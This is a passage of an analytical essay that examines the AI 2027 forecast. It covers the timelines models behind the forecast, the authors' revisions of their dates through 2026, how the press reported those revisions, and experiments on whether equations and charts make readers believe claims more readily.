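A commenter on the critique took roughly that view. The commenter had the impression that the authors had either tuned the technical details to fit their intuitions or ignored those details altogether. The commenter argued that if a function is very sensitive to small changes and its author picks whatever values feel right, the author might as well draw the graph by hand. The commenter still gave some weight to the intuitions of people with a good forecasting record, but considered them a different kind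 of evidence from extrapolating a measured trend.

Another commenter thought the model had a more modest purpose. In this commenter's view, the authors had broad arguments that AI might soon matter enormously, wrote scenarios that seemed to follow from them, and used the supplement to check that the scenarios did not contradict known trends. The commenter added that nobody forecasts something so complicated by extending one line, though parts of the supplement had perhaps "ended up communicating too much objectivity".

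The changes in the two men's median forecasts count against the simplest form of the accusation, that the model was built only to justify 2027. The modelling moved their medians in opposite directions. Lifland moved from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected, and then to 2031 after the final versions. Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved from 2027 to 2028. He credited the benchmarks and gaps argument, although he suspected that he found it convincing because recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from training larger models, had already shaped his intuitions. Their medians were eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart at publication.

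These shifts were small compared with the earlier ones. Lifland's median moved 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and 25 of those years came before he mentions the model. He attributes them to surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, probably to GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's revised date, and partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. He also conceded that he had probably adjusted the parameters somewhat to suit his beliefs, despite trying not to.

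The model was also an easy consistency check to pass. The physicist drew six curves that each fitted METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Five reached a superhuman coder somewhere between mid-2026 and 2035, depending on the threshold, and the sixth levelled off without ever reaching one. Passing the check shows that a forecast of 2027 was not absurd, but a forecast of 2031 would have passed too.

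The model thus had a little influence on the authors' beliefs and almost none on the story's date. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 two months before publication, but the story's date did not change. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that changing it "would be annoying". The simulation gave the scenario's date only rhetorical support, because the date would have been the same without it.

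It is less clear how far the team presented the simulation as the source of the date. The front page said only that trend extrapolations, wargames and other work had informed the scenario. But Alexander, in his announcement, offered the research supplements as proof that the team could "show receipts", and Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the research as a reason to take the scenario seriously.

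Lifland thought the supplement should perhaps have warned readers more prominently that it relied on judgement as well as trends. He had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for leaving this out and said he might be a hypocrite. He hesitated to add a warning because he feared that many readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. A graph at the top of the supplement did show how much the result depended on who supplied the estimates, since it placed three forecasts side by side, including one from FutureSearch with a median of 2032.

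### The chart of the accelerating curve

Readers who did not open the supplement could still see a chart of METR's measurements in a side note to the story, headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". A curve rose steeply through the measurements towards that date. The physicist found that no version of the model had produced the curve.

According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the one before, but the model used 10%. At 15% rather than 10%, the horizon reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in 28 months instead of 37 and becomes infinite after 30 months instead of 45, assuming the model's median starting values and no speed-up from AI research.

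The chart's data also contained errors. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes, when METR had measured 15, and it left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors told the physicist that those horizons were too short to mean anything, but they had kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, compared with two for GPT-3. The curve fitted visibly worse in a later version that included the missing points.

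Lifland said the team had extended an accelerating curve and picked the 15% so that a superhuman coder would arrive at about the right time for the story. The higher rate was a crude substitute for the speed-up from AI research, which the curve left out. He had meant to replace the curve with a trajectory from the simulation but ran out of time before the launch. After the physicist objected, he plotted the simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that the published curve barely fell within their range.

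People also used the chart to assess new AI models. Alexander posted a version on his blog as "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo shared one on Twitter and said that a newly measured model was consistent with the prediction, but that it was far too early to tell. This use of the chart is the clearest case of rhetorical support in the project. Comparing new models with the curve can't test the simulation, because the simulation did not make the prediction. The curve also gave no independent support to the date in the story, because the authors had chosen its shape to arrive at that date.

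One forum user called the chart deceptive and asked why the team had not run the simulation until it produced a trajectory that matched the story. The user worried that "the math lends credibility without being that relevant to the real decisions". Kokotajlo agreed that sampling a real trajectory would have been better, but said it would have taken more time and that the approximation had seemed good enough given how uncertain everything was.

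According to Lifland, a correct chart would have shown the newest models slightly above the predicted trend instead of on it, which would have been weak evidence for even earlier dates. That makes deliberate deception less likely, but readers still could not use the chart to compare the new results with the actual forecast.

### The audience and the dispute over the title

The AI Futures Project reported in its own round-up that almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on Glenn Beck's show, and he and Lifland spoke to the legal and security outlet *Lawfare*. Lifland said the response was at about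 the 90th percentile of his expectations.

The evidence of political influence is much weaker. The round-up mentions attention from policymakers and invites people working on AI policy to join the team's wargame, but names no official who used the forecast to make a decision.

The team also offered to bet with sceptics. In one of the first two bets it confirmed, it staked $100 at even odds that AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Readers could learn more about the team's beliefs from this bet than from the title. Even odds on that date are fair for someone whose median is December 2028, the result of Lifland's benchmarks and gaps simulation.

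The title came out of a survey within the team. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post in which he anticipated much of the following four years. Colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. He now thinks that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long objected to people trading predictions of when AGI will arrive, said afterwards that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained before the launch. Another critic asked why authors with medians of 2028 and 2031 had not set the story in 2029 or 2030. The critic warned that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will conclude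 that the authors are always wrong and ignore the rest of what they said.

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors answered that using a modal year is fair as long as the authors say so and the year is not at the extremes of their forecasts. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee. The co-author did not remember attention being explicitly considered, but thought in hindsight that arguing for a year between the authors' medians would have been reasonable.

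Some defended the title on other grounds. One commenter argued that nobody would blame the authors for it if AI progress was dramatic by the end of 2027, and that choosing "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it was not. Another thought people should warn loudly about a serious danger even when they consider it less than 50% likely to arrive so soon. That is a good reason to write a story about 2027, but a weaker one for putting the year in the title, where there is no room for the probability. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, although he still believed that many had shifted their views in the right direction by taking an early arrival seriously.

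### The "delayed" date of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the team released a new model with later dates, and the following month several newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its date for the end of humanity. *The Guardian* wrote that a leading expert "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine *Inc.* said Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. Even in the story, the AI does not kill people until 2030, and it does so in only one of the two endings.

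The team listed errors in the press coverage in AI Futures Project's January 2026 history. The team said that *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Several papers, including *The Independent* and *The Washington Post*, had compared the old modal year with a different kind of number, the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median value. That date can differ considerably from the median of the simulations.

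The same papers attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the website's calculation used Lifland's parameters, as stated beside the graph. The size of the apparent delay depends heavily on which two numbers are compared. The last row of the table illustrates how far the mistakes can compound, and its figure does not appear in any of the articles.

| Comparison of April 2025 with January 2026 | Apparent delay |
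|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year, then and now | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, then and now | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI, then and now | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old modal year and Lifland's new median for AGI | About 7.5 years |

The team accepted part of the blame. It said that comparing a mode with another kind of date was wrong but that the issue was "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default, and added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* saying that the authors had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. To measure the change properly in January 2026, a journalist needed Kokotajlo's median from the previous April, but the team had given the most prominence to the date in the title.

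## The AI Futures Model and the revised dates of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which covers the path from partly automated coding to superintelligence. The new model put full coding automation several years later than the old one had. Three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, and by November the team again expected the crucial year to be 2027.

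The forecasts concern two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also replaces the people who decide what to investigate, so a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

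| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### How coding and research taste feed back into progress

The model starts from effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI systems can do more of the coding in AI research, and they also improve at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Help with coding lets a company run experiments faster, though it still needs chips to run them on. Better taste makes each experiment more useful. The model multiplies the two effects:

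research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research effort then improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute, and the cycle begins again. The model includes diminishing returns, because the easiest improvements come first:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The parameter β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. If β were 0.5, a company whose algorithms had become 100 times as efficient would need ten times the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate. Progress accelerates when AI adds to research effort faster than improvements get harder.

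The model rates an AI's taste by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the median human researcher, and each step up multiplies the value of the research. In August 2026 Lifland assumed a top researcher's taste was worth four times a median researcher's. In the model, AI replaces any human researcher whose taste is worse than its own. At first this replaces only the weakest researchers and barely raises the company's average taste, but later the average rises quickly.

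These equations do not determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so in the December version the authors guessed the METR time horizon such a coder would require and extrapolated the trend to find the matching effective compute. One of them noted that the model could have used the biological anchors for this step instead.

### Three to five years later

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. The earlier models interpolated the speed-up between two chosen values, whereas the new one calculates it from coding labour and research taste. An AI that doubles the speed of coding does not double the speed of research, because researchers still have to choose experiments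 and wait for chips.

A shift of this size is plausible, since Lifland's median date moved about four years later when the computational physicist removed the speed-up entirely from one of the AI 2027 models. Much of the delay therefore came from changes to the equations rather than from developments in AI since April 2025.

Visitors to the model's website can change its parameters and see how the dates shift, so outsiders can easily run a sensitivity analysis. The most important parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. When one reader set it so that every doubling takes the same amount, the model's date for the automated coder was 2042. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Its author doubted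 that anyone could determine the parameter's value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

The note offers a smaller model that does not separate coding from taste. The model predicts nearly complete automation of AI research in about 2032, close to the date Lifland then gave for the automated coder, an easier milestone. The note also argues that rough estimates of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, would give much narrower ranges than time horizons. The AI Futures team made uplift its preferred method six months later.

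### What changed in April 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons, which mix new measurements with new judgements.

| Change | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|
| Switch to METR's enlarged set of tasks | New measurement of mostly the same models |
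| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| Present doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | New data and a fresh analysis of old data |
| Kokotajlo's required 80% horizon cut from three years to one | New judgement |

In a simplified calculation, about three-quarters of the combined effect of Kokotajlo's two changes comes from the shorter doubling time. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes, METR's figure for Opus 4.6, and doubles at a constant rate. With a requirement of three working years and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the wait is 68 months. Cutting the doubling time to four months reduces the wait to 49 months, and cutting the requirement to one year then reduces it to 43. Growth accelerates in the full model, so its waits are shorter. Lifland's revision is consistent with this result, since his median moved about as far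 without any reported cut in the requirement.

The doubling time was only partly new evidence, because METR's larger set of tasks had lowered the estimate even for models it had already tested. Opus 4.6 also affected Kokotajlo's date twice, once through its measured horizon and once when he lowered the requirement because of its "impressiveness". He could reasonably do both if the model was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested, but the second step relied on his impression of it.

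### Dates from coding uplift

By August the team had concluded that time horizons had serious weaknesses as a way to forecast the automated coder. Nobody knew which horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the required effective compute, one from coding uplift and one from AI companies' revenue.

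The uplift method also has a simple version that anyone can work out without the full model. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. If that gain doubles at a constant rate:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028. The table varies the present uplift and the doubling time.

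| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Months if the gain doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | 31 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | 9 |

The required uplift matters much less. Using the full model's median requirement of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The uplift method has a fairly well-defined target, but nobody has a good measurement of AI companies' current uplift. The time horizon method had the opposite problem, because its starting point was measured but forecasters could place its target almost anywhere.

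Both ends of the range have known biases. METR thought its result, an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps them. In their answers, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain doubled about every two months. Extrapolating those answers from April would have put the arrival of the automated coder in about September 2026, one month after the update appeared.

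Kokotajlo discounted the survey results. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest Anthropic model was ahead of the company's long-run trend, and he raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that staff exaggeration would not affect the growth rate unless it was itself growing. He is right about the rate, but the date also depends on the present level, and cutting the reported gain from 3 to 1, as he did, adds eight months.

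The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with AI capability, and the authors guess how much revenue a company will have when it reaches the automated coder milestone. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, but they expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog trusted this method least, because much of the revenue came from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models became.

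### Whether three methods agreed independently

Kokotajlo used time horizons, uplift and revenue to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, and was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three methods are not fully independent, because each one only sets the effective compute required, and the same model then calculates when a company will reach it. If that model overestimates how fast effective compute will grow, all three dates will be too early.

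The same person, Kokotajlo, also chose the inputs for all three. He had published a median of mid-2028 in April, and his uplift estimates imply about four doublings of five months each, which is easy to work out without a computer. He could have chosen very different inputs. With the low end of METR's study, the simple uplift method would have given 2030.

The authors disclosed this problem. "It's possible that we were subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views," they wrote. They said they had done their best not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

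Setting parameters without looking at the results guards against adjusting them to produce an expected date, but that expectation can still influence the choice of parameters. A stronger test would have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's work. Until then, the agreement between the methods is best treated as a check on whether Kokotajlo's beliefs about uplift, revenue and time horizons are consistent with one another.

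A reader noticed in August that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that outperforms top experts had not moved closer together, although they shared a model and much of the same evidence. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. As in 2025, he also placed his own date later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

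### Grading AI 2027 against events

The team also used the AI 2027 scenario to forecast, by measuring how quickly events were following it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a pace, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. In February the overall pace was about 65%. A note added in July raised this to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%.

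These figures depend on how the team averaged the predictions. In February it averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue before combining them, and got an overall pace of 58% to 66% of the scenario's. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a worse guide. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace it would arrive after 40 months, in the summer of 2028, and at 84% after 27 months, in the summer of 2027.

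By August the team had also changed its list of predictions. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions as out of date, and it graded public and internal research uplift separately for the first time. The rise from 65% therefore reflects changes to the list as well as a change in the speed of AI progress.

One critic pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, research uplift in early 2026 was only 17% of the predicted level. The higher overall figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres. The team explained that it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which made the later gains look further behind schedule. The team's largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. After a reader argued that public attention has no bearing on the speed of AI progress, one of the authors replied that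 perhaps they should have left it out. The argument is reasonable, but removing the worst prediction after seeing the results would also make the score look better.

Naam compared the scenario with data on work inside AI companies and found a much larger shortfall. At Google, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was about 16 minutes after he adjusted for faulty tasks. The scenario overestimated these task lengths by more than a factor of 100. Part of the gap comes from comparing messy work with tidy tests, and AI 2027 had predicted that results on the two would differ. But a score based mainly on benchmarks and spending would not reflect the gap.

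Kokotajlo used the pace as a fourth method for dating the automated coder. A pace of 75% gave mid-2027 and a pace of 60% gave early 2028, and he again saw an "interesting convergence" with his other methods. Only the 60% pace comes close to the May 2028 date from his simple uplift calculation, and that pace is below the team's published range.

### November 2026 and the return to 2027

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure can be reproduced from the more exact estimate of 1.9 that Naam quotes from METR, since 80% of the extra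 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 for the ends of METR's range.

The model had failed a test within three months. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, it had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave several calculations.

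| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks, extended | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on a capability index, extended | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

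The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed. The authors kept its equations and parameter ranges and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to learn from new data if the model is roughly right. But the remaining runs had very low probability under the model, and they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than is typical of runs that reach 1.7 in November. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

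Most of these methods also depend on information from one company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution could be well below 1.7, and the new dates would have much less support.

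In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating 2027 as the baseline, and thought many of them were correcting for not having reacted to evidence that had been public for months.

The authors calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, nine months earlier, they had estimated that it was far behind. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) misread the comparison and reported that the team had moved its own dates forward by five months, but Lifland's median had moved by about three years.

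### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November post is headed "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the forecast in the text adds the condition that there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The team had adopted a similar condition in August, saying that its dates assumed AI progress would be as fast as technically feasible. Until then, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, although the team had thought little about this and some members had assumed the opposite. Part of any difference between an April date and an August date may therefore come from this change in what the team was forecasting.

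The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work on safety grounds in 2026. Under the August wording, even a short pause arguably means progress was slower than it could have been, so a missed date would not count against the forecaster. The November wording is better, since a two-week pause is probably not "substantial", but it sets no minimum length for a pause that would be.

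People may also apply the condition unevenly. They may blame a pause if the AI arrives late, but credit the forecaster if it arrives on time despite a pause, since a pause could only have delayed it. Suppose five of ten forecasts come true, and slowdowns affect two of the successes and two of the failures. Someone who excuses only the two failures will report a success rate of 63%, while someone who sets aside all four affected forecasts will report 50%. The team could avoid this by saying in advance what counts as a slowdown, or by publishing an unconditional date as well.

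The conditional version is useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because the government needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. An unconditional date mixes that with a guess about the government's own decision. The authors may also be better at technical forecasts than political ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo also argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI. If so, the conditional forecast will cover less and less of what most readers want to know.

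The team is trying to make the condition false. Its November forecast calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and eight days later the AI Futures Project published a proposal for slowing frontier development by reallocating computing power. If companies adopt the proposal, it will be impossible to tell whether the 2027 date was right.

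## Whether publishing a weak model informs or misleads

Eli Lifland and the computational physicist who criticized his AI 2027 model agreed that it contained mistakes and relied on a good deal of judgement, but they disagreed about whether he should have published it in that state. Psychologists can test part of their dispute by measuring whether people believe a claim more readily when it comes with an equation, a chart or a range of numbers.

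### Experiments with equations and charts

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. To test this, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, that introduced an unrelated equation from a paper on reaction times.

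| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain in rating from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains in the last three rows were statistically significant. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read fewer. But the overall effect was small, less than a quarter of the standard deviation between participants, and Eriksson did not test whether the scientists resisted it because of their mathematical training. His equation was meaningless, so the experiment measures respect for mathematics that readers cannot follow, whereas most readers can follow the Drake equation.

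Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University claimed in 2014 that even a chart anyone can understand makes a statement more convincing. Tal's *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015) describes their three experiments. In the first, 61 people read that a new drug had cut the share of people catching colds from 87% to 47%, and half of them also saw these numbers in a bar chart. About 97% of those who saw the chart believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the others. In the second, 56 students rated a drug's effectiveness at 5.75 out of 9 with a chart and 4.66 without one, and the chart had more effect on those who said they believed in science. In the third, which involved 57 shoppers, those who saw a drug's chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, and the others expected about four. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research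 for reporters, repeated the pair's warning that companies could easily abuse the prestige of science.

The most striking of these results depended on only eleven people who doubted the drug, ten without the chart and one with it. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) reported four attempts to repeat the chart experiments, with 623 participants in all. Dragicevic and Jansen suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink thought they had ruled this out, but they had only asked students to recall a percentage half an hour later, which tests memory. Dragicevic and Jansen instead asked how many of 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold would still catch one after taking the drug.

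The chart did not make people more convinced in any of the four experiments, and in the last one, with American participants, it made them less convinced. Across all four, it slightly improved understanding and probably reduced belief in the drug. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the original ones. FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, lists theirs as the only attempt and records it as a failure. The original result also calls for caution because Cornell found in 2018 that Wansink had committed scientific misconduct, and journals had retracted 18 of his papers by 2020. The original paper had not been retracted when Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* appeared.

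A chart can still mislead through what its maker chooses to plot. A courtroom graphics specialist replied to Tal in the same magazine by redrawing his drug chart, in which 87% of people fell ill without the drug and 47% with it. The same results mean that the share who stayed well rose from 13% to 53%, so the specialist changed the label from "40% less sick" to "300% healthier". Forecasters have a similar choice between announcing a modal year and a median.

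### Stating the uncertainty

Many experts fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit how uncertain their numbers are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. One group saw only a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw the estimate with a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

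| What participants read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the source (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and hardly affected trust in the source. A verbal warning lowered both more. In the fifth experiment, some readers of a BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They thought the figure was less certain than other readers did, but trusted it about as much.

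Other results are less encouraging for forecasters. Doubling or halving the width of the range did not clearly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem less certain.

*Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, which works on AI forecasting, concludes that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is reasonable for official statistics, but van der Bles and colleagues deliberately studied facts about the past and present. They note that earlier research found people generally averse to uncertainty when making decisions about the future. Their unemployment range was also only about 5% either side of the estimate, while Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from October 2025 to 2039.

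These experiments suggest that mathematics can impress people who cannot check it and that an honest range does little harm to trust. But none of them used a long-range forecast, so they don't show how many people believed in an early date for superhuman AI because it came with a simulation.

### The case for a "least bad" model

Lifland defended his model to the physicist as imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and challenged critics to build a better one. He thought publishing his model would show readers where the team's estimates came from and let others correct or extend it.

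Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of epidemics and societies, argued more generally in his 2008 essay *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. The World3 team had defended its work in much the same way. Epstein also listed 16 reasons other than prediction to build a model, including deciding what data to collect, finding out which uncertainties matter most and disciplining arguments about policy.

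The response to *AI 2027* supports Lifland's view that publishing a model helps to get it corrected. He estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. Before publication, he sent the model's write-up to everyone reviewing later drafts of the story, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. He asked the FutureSearch forecasters mainly for the model's parameter values, not for opinions on its structure. No reviewer raised the problems that the physicist later found by running the public code.

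Publishing the model did get it reviewed, but the physicist's critique appeared about two months after the story, which by then had reached a mass audience. Only a small and unusual part of that audience reads corrections on a specialist forum. Lifland could have had the same technical benefit by releasing the code to critics first, though this would have delayed publication.

The "least bad" argument also compares the model only with other models. One commenter objected that nobody should grade an analysis on a curve, because the best forecast available may still be too poor to rely on. Another pointed out that a critic can show a model is wrong without having a replacement. Lifland's comparison helps someone who must choose a forecast, but it gives them no reason to be confident in it.

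Epstein's argument has a similar limit. Most of his reasons are about what people learn by building a model or changing its inputs. They justify publishing the program and its assumptions but give little support to publicizing a single date it produces.

### Toy models and life decisions

The physicist was at first content to wait for the forecast to fail, but wrote the critique when the story kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views. The physicist suspected that the forecast had spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. The physicist objected mainly to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", and argued that people in physics take a model seriously only if it has a strong conceptual justification or matches existing data.

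Some informal evidence suggests that readers misunderstood what the model was for. A person who had worked on *AI 2027* wondered in the discussion whether it would have been better to publish no supplements. A reader replied that most people they had talked to about the project outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story. Kokotajlo thought this undersold the models, and said the team would have rewritten the story if the models had made 2027 look implausible. The reader's acquaintances are not a representative sample, but most of them had made the mistake that the physicist feared.

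A defender argued that intuition is also a model and deserves no special status, and asked what less shoddy model people should base their decisions on. A critic replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, which suggested that Soviet output would overtake American output.

In the 1961 edition, Samuelson put Soviet output at about half the American level but growing faster, and suggested that it might catch up as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. The calculation behind such dates is simple:

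years until overtaking = ln(American output ÷ Soviet output) ÷ difference in growth rates

Starting from half the American level, Soviet output would have had to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than American output to catch up by 1984, or 1.9 points faster to catch up by 1997. With a gap of only half a point, catching up would have taken 139 years. In the 1980 edition, the dates were 2002 and 2012, which were 15 to 18 years later than the dates given 19 years before. This is close to the pattern Yudkowsky attributed to biological estimates of when AI would arrive. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without overtaking the United States.

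Samuelson's forecast probably did mislead students, who could not check the Soviet growth figures for themselves. The case is weaker evidence that they would have been better off without a calculation. Samuelson's mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would keep its lead in growth, and he could have made the same assumption without numbers. Because he gave dates, later readers can at least see that the forecast failed and that he kept moving the dates. But he repeated the exercise for about two decades, so making an explicit prediction is not enough. Somebody also has to compare it with what happened and ask the author to explain the difference.

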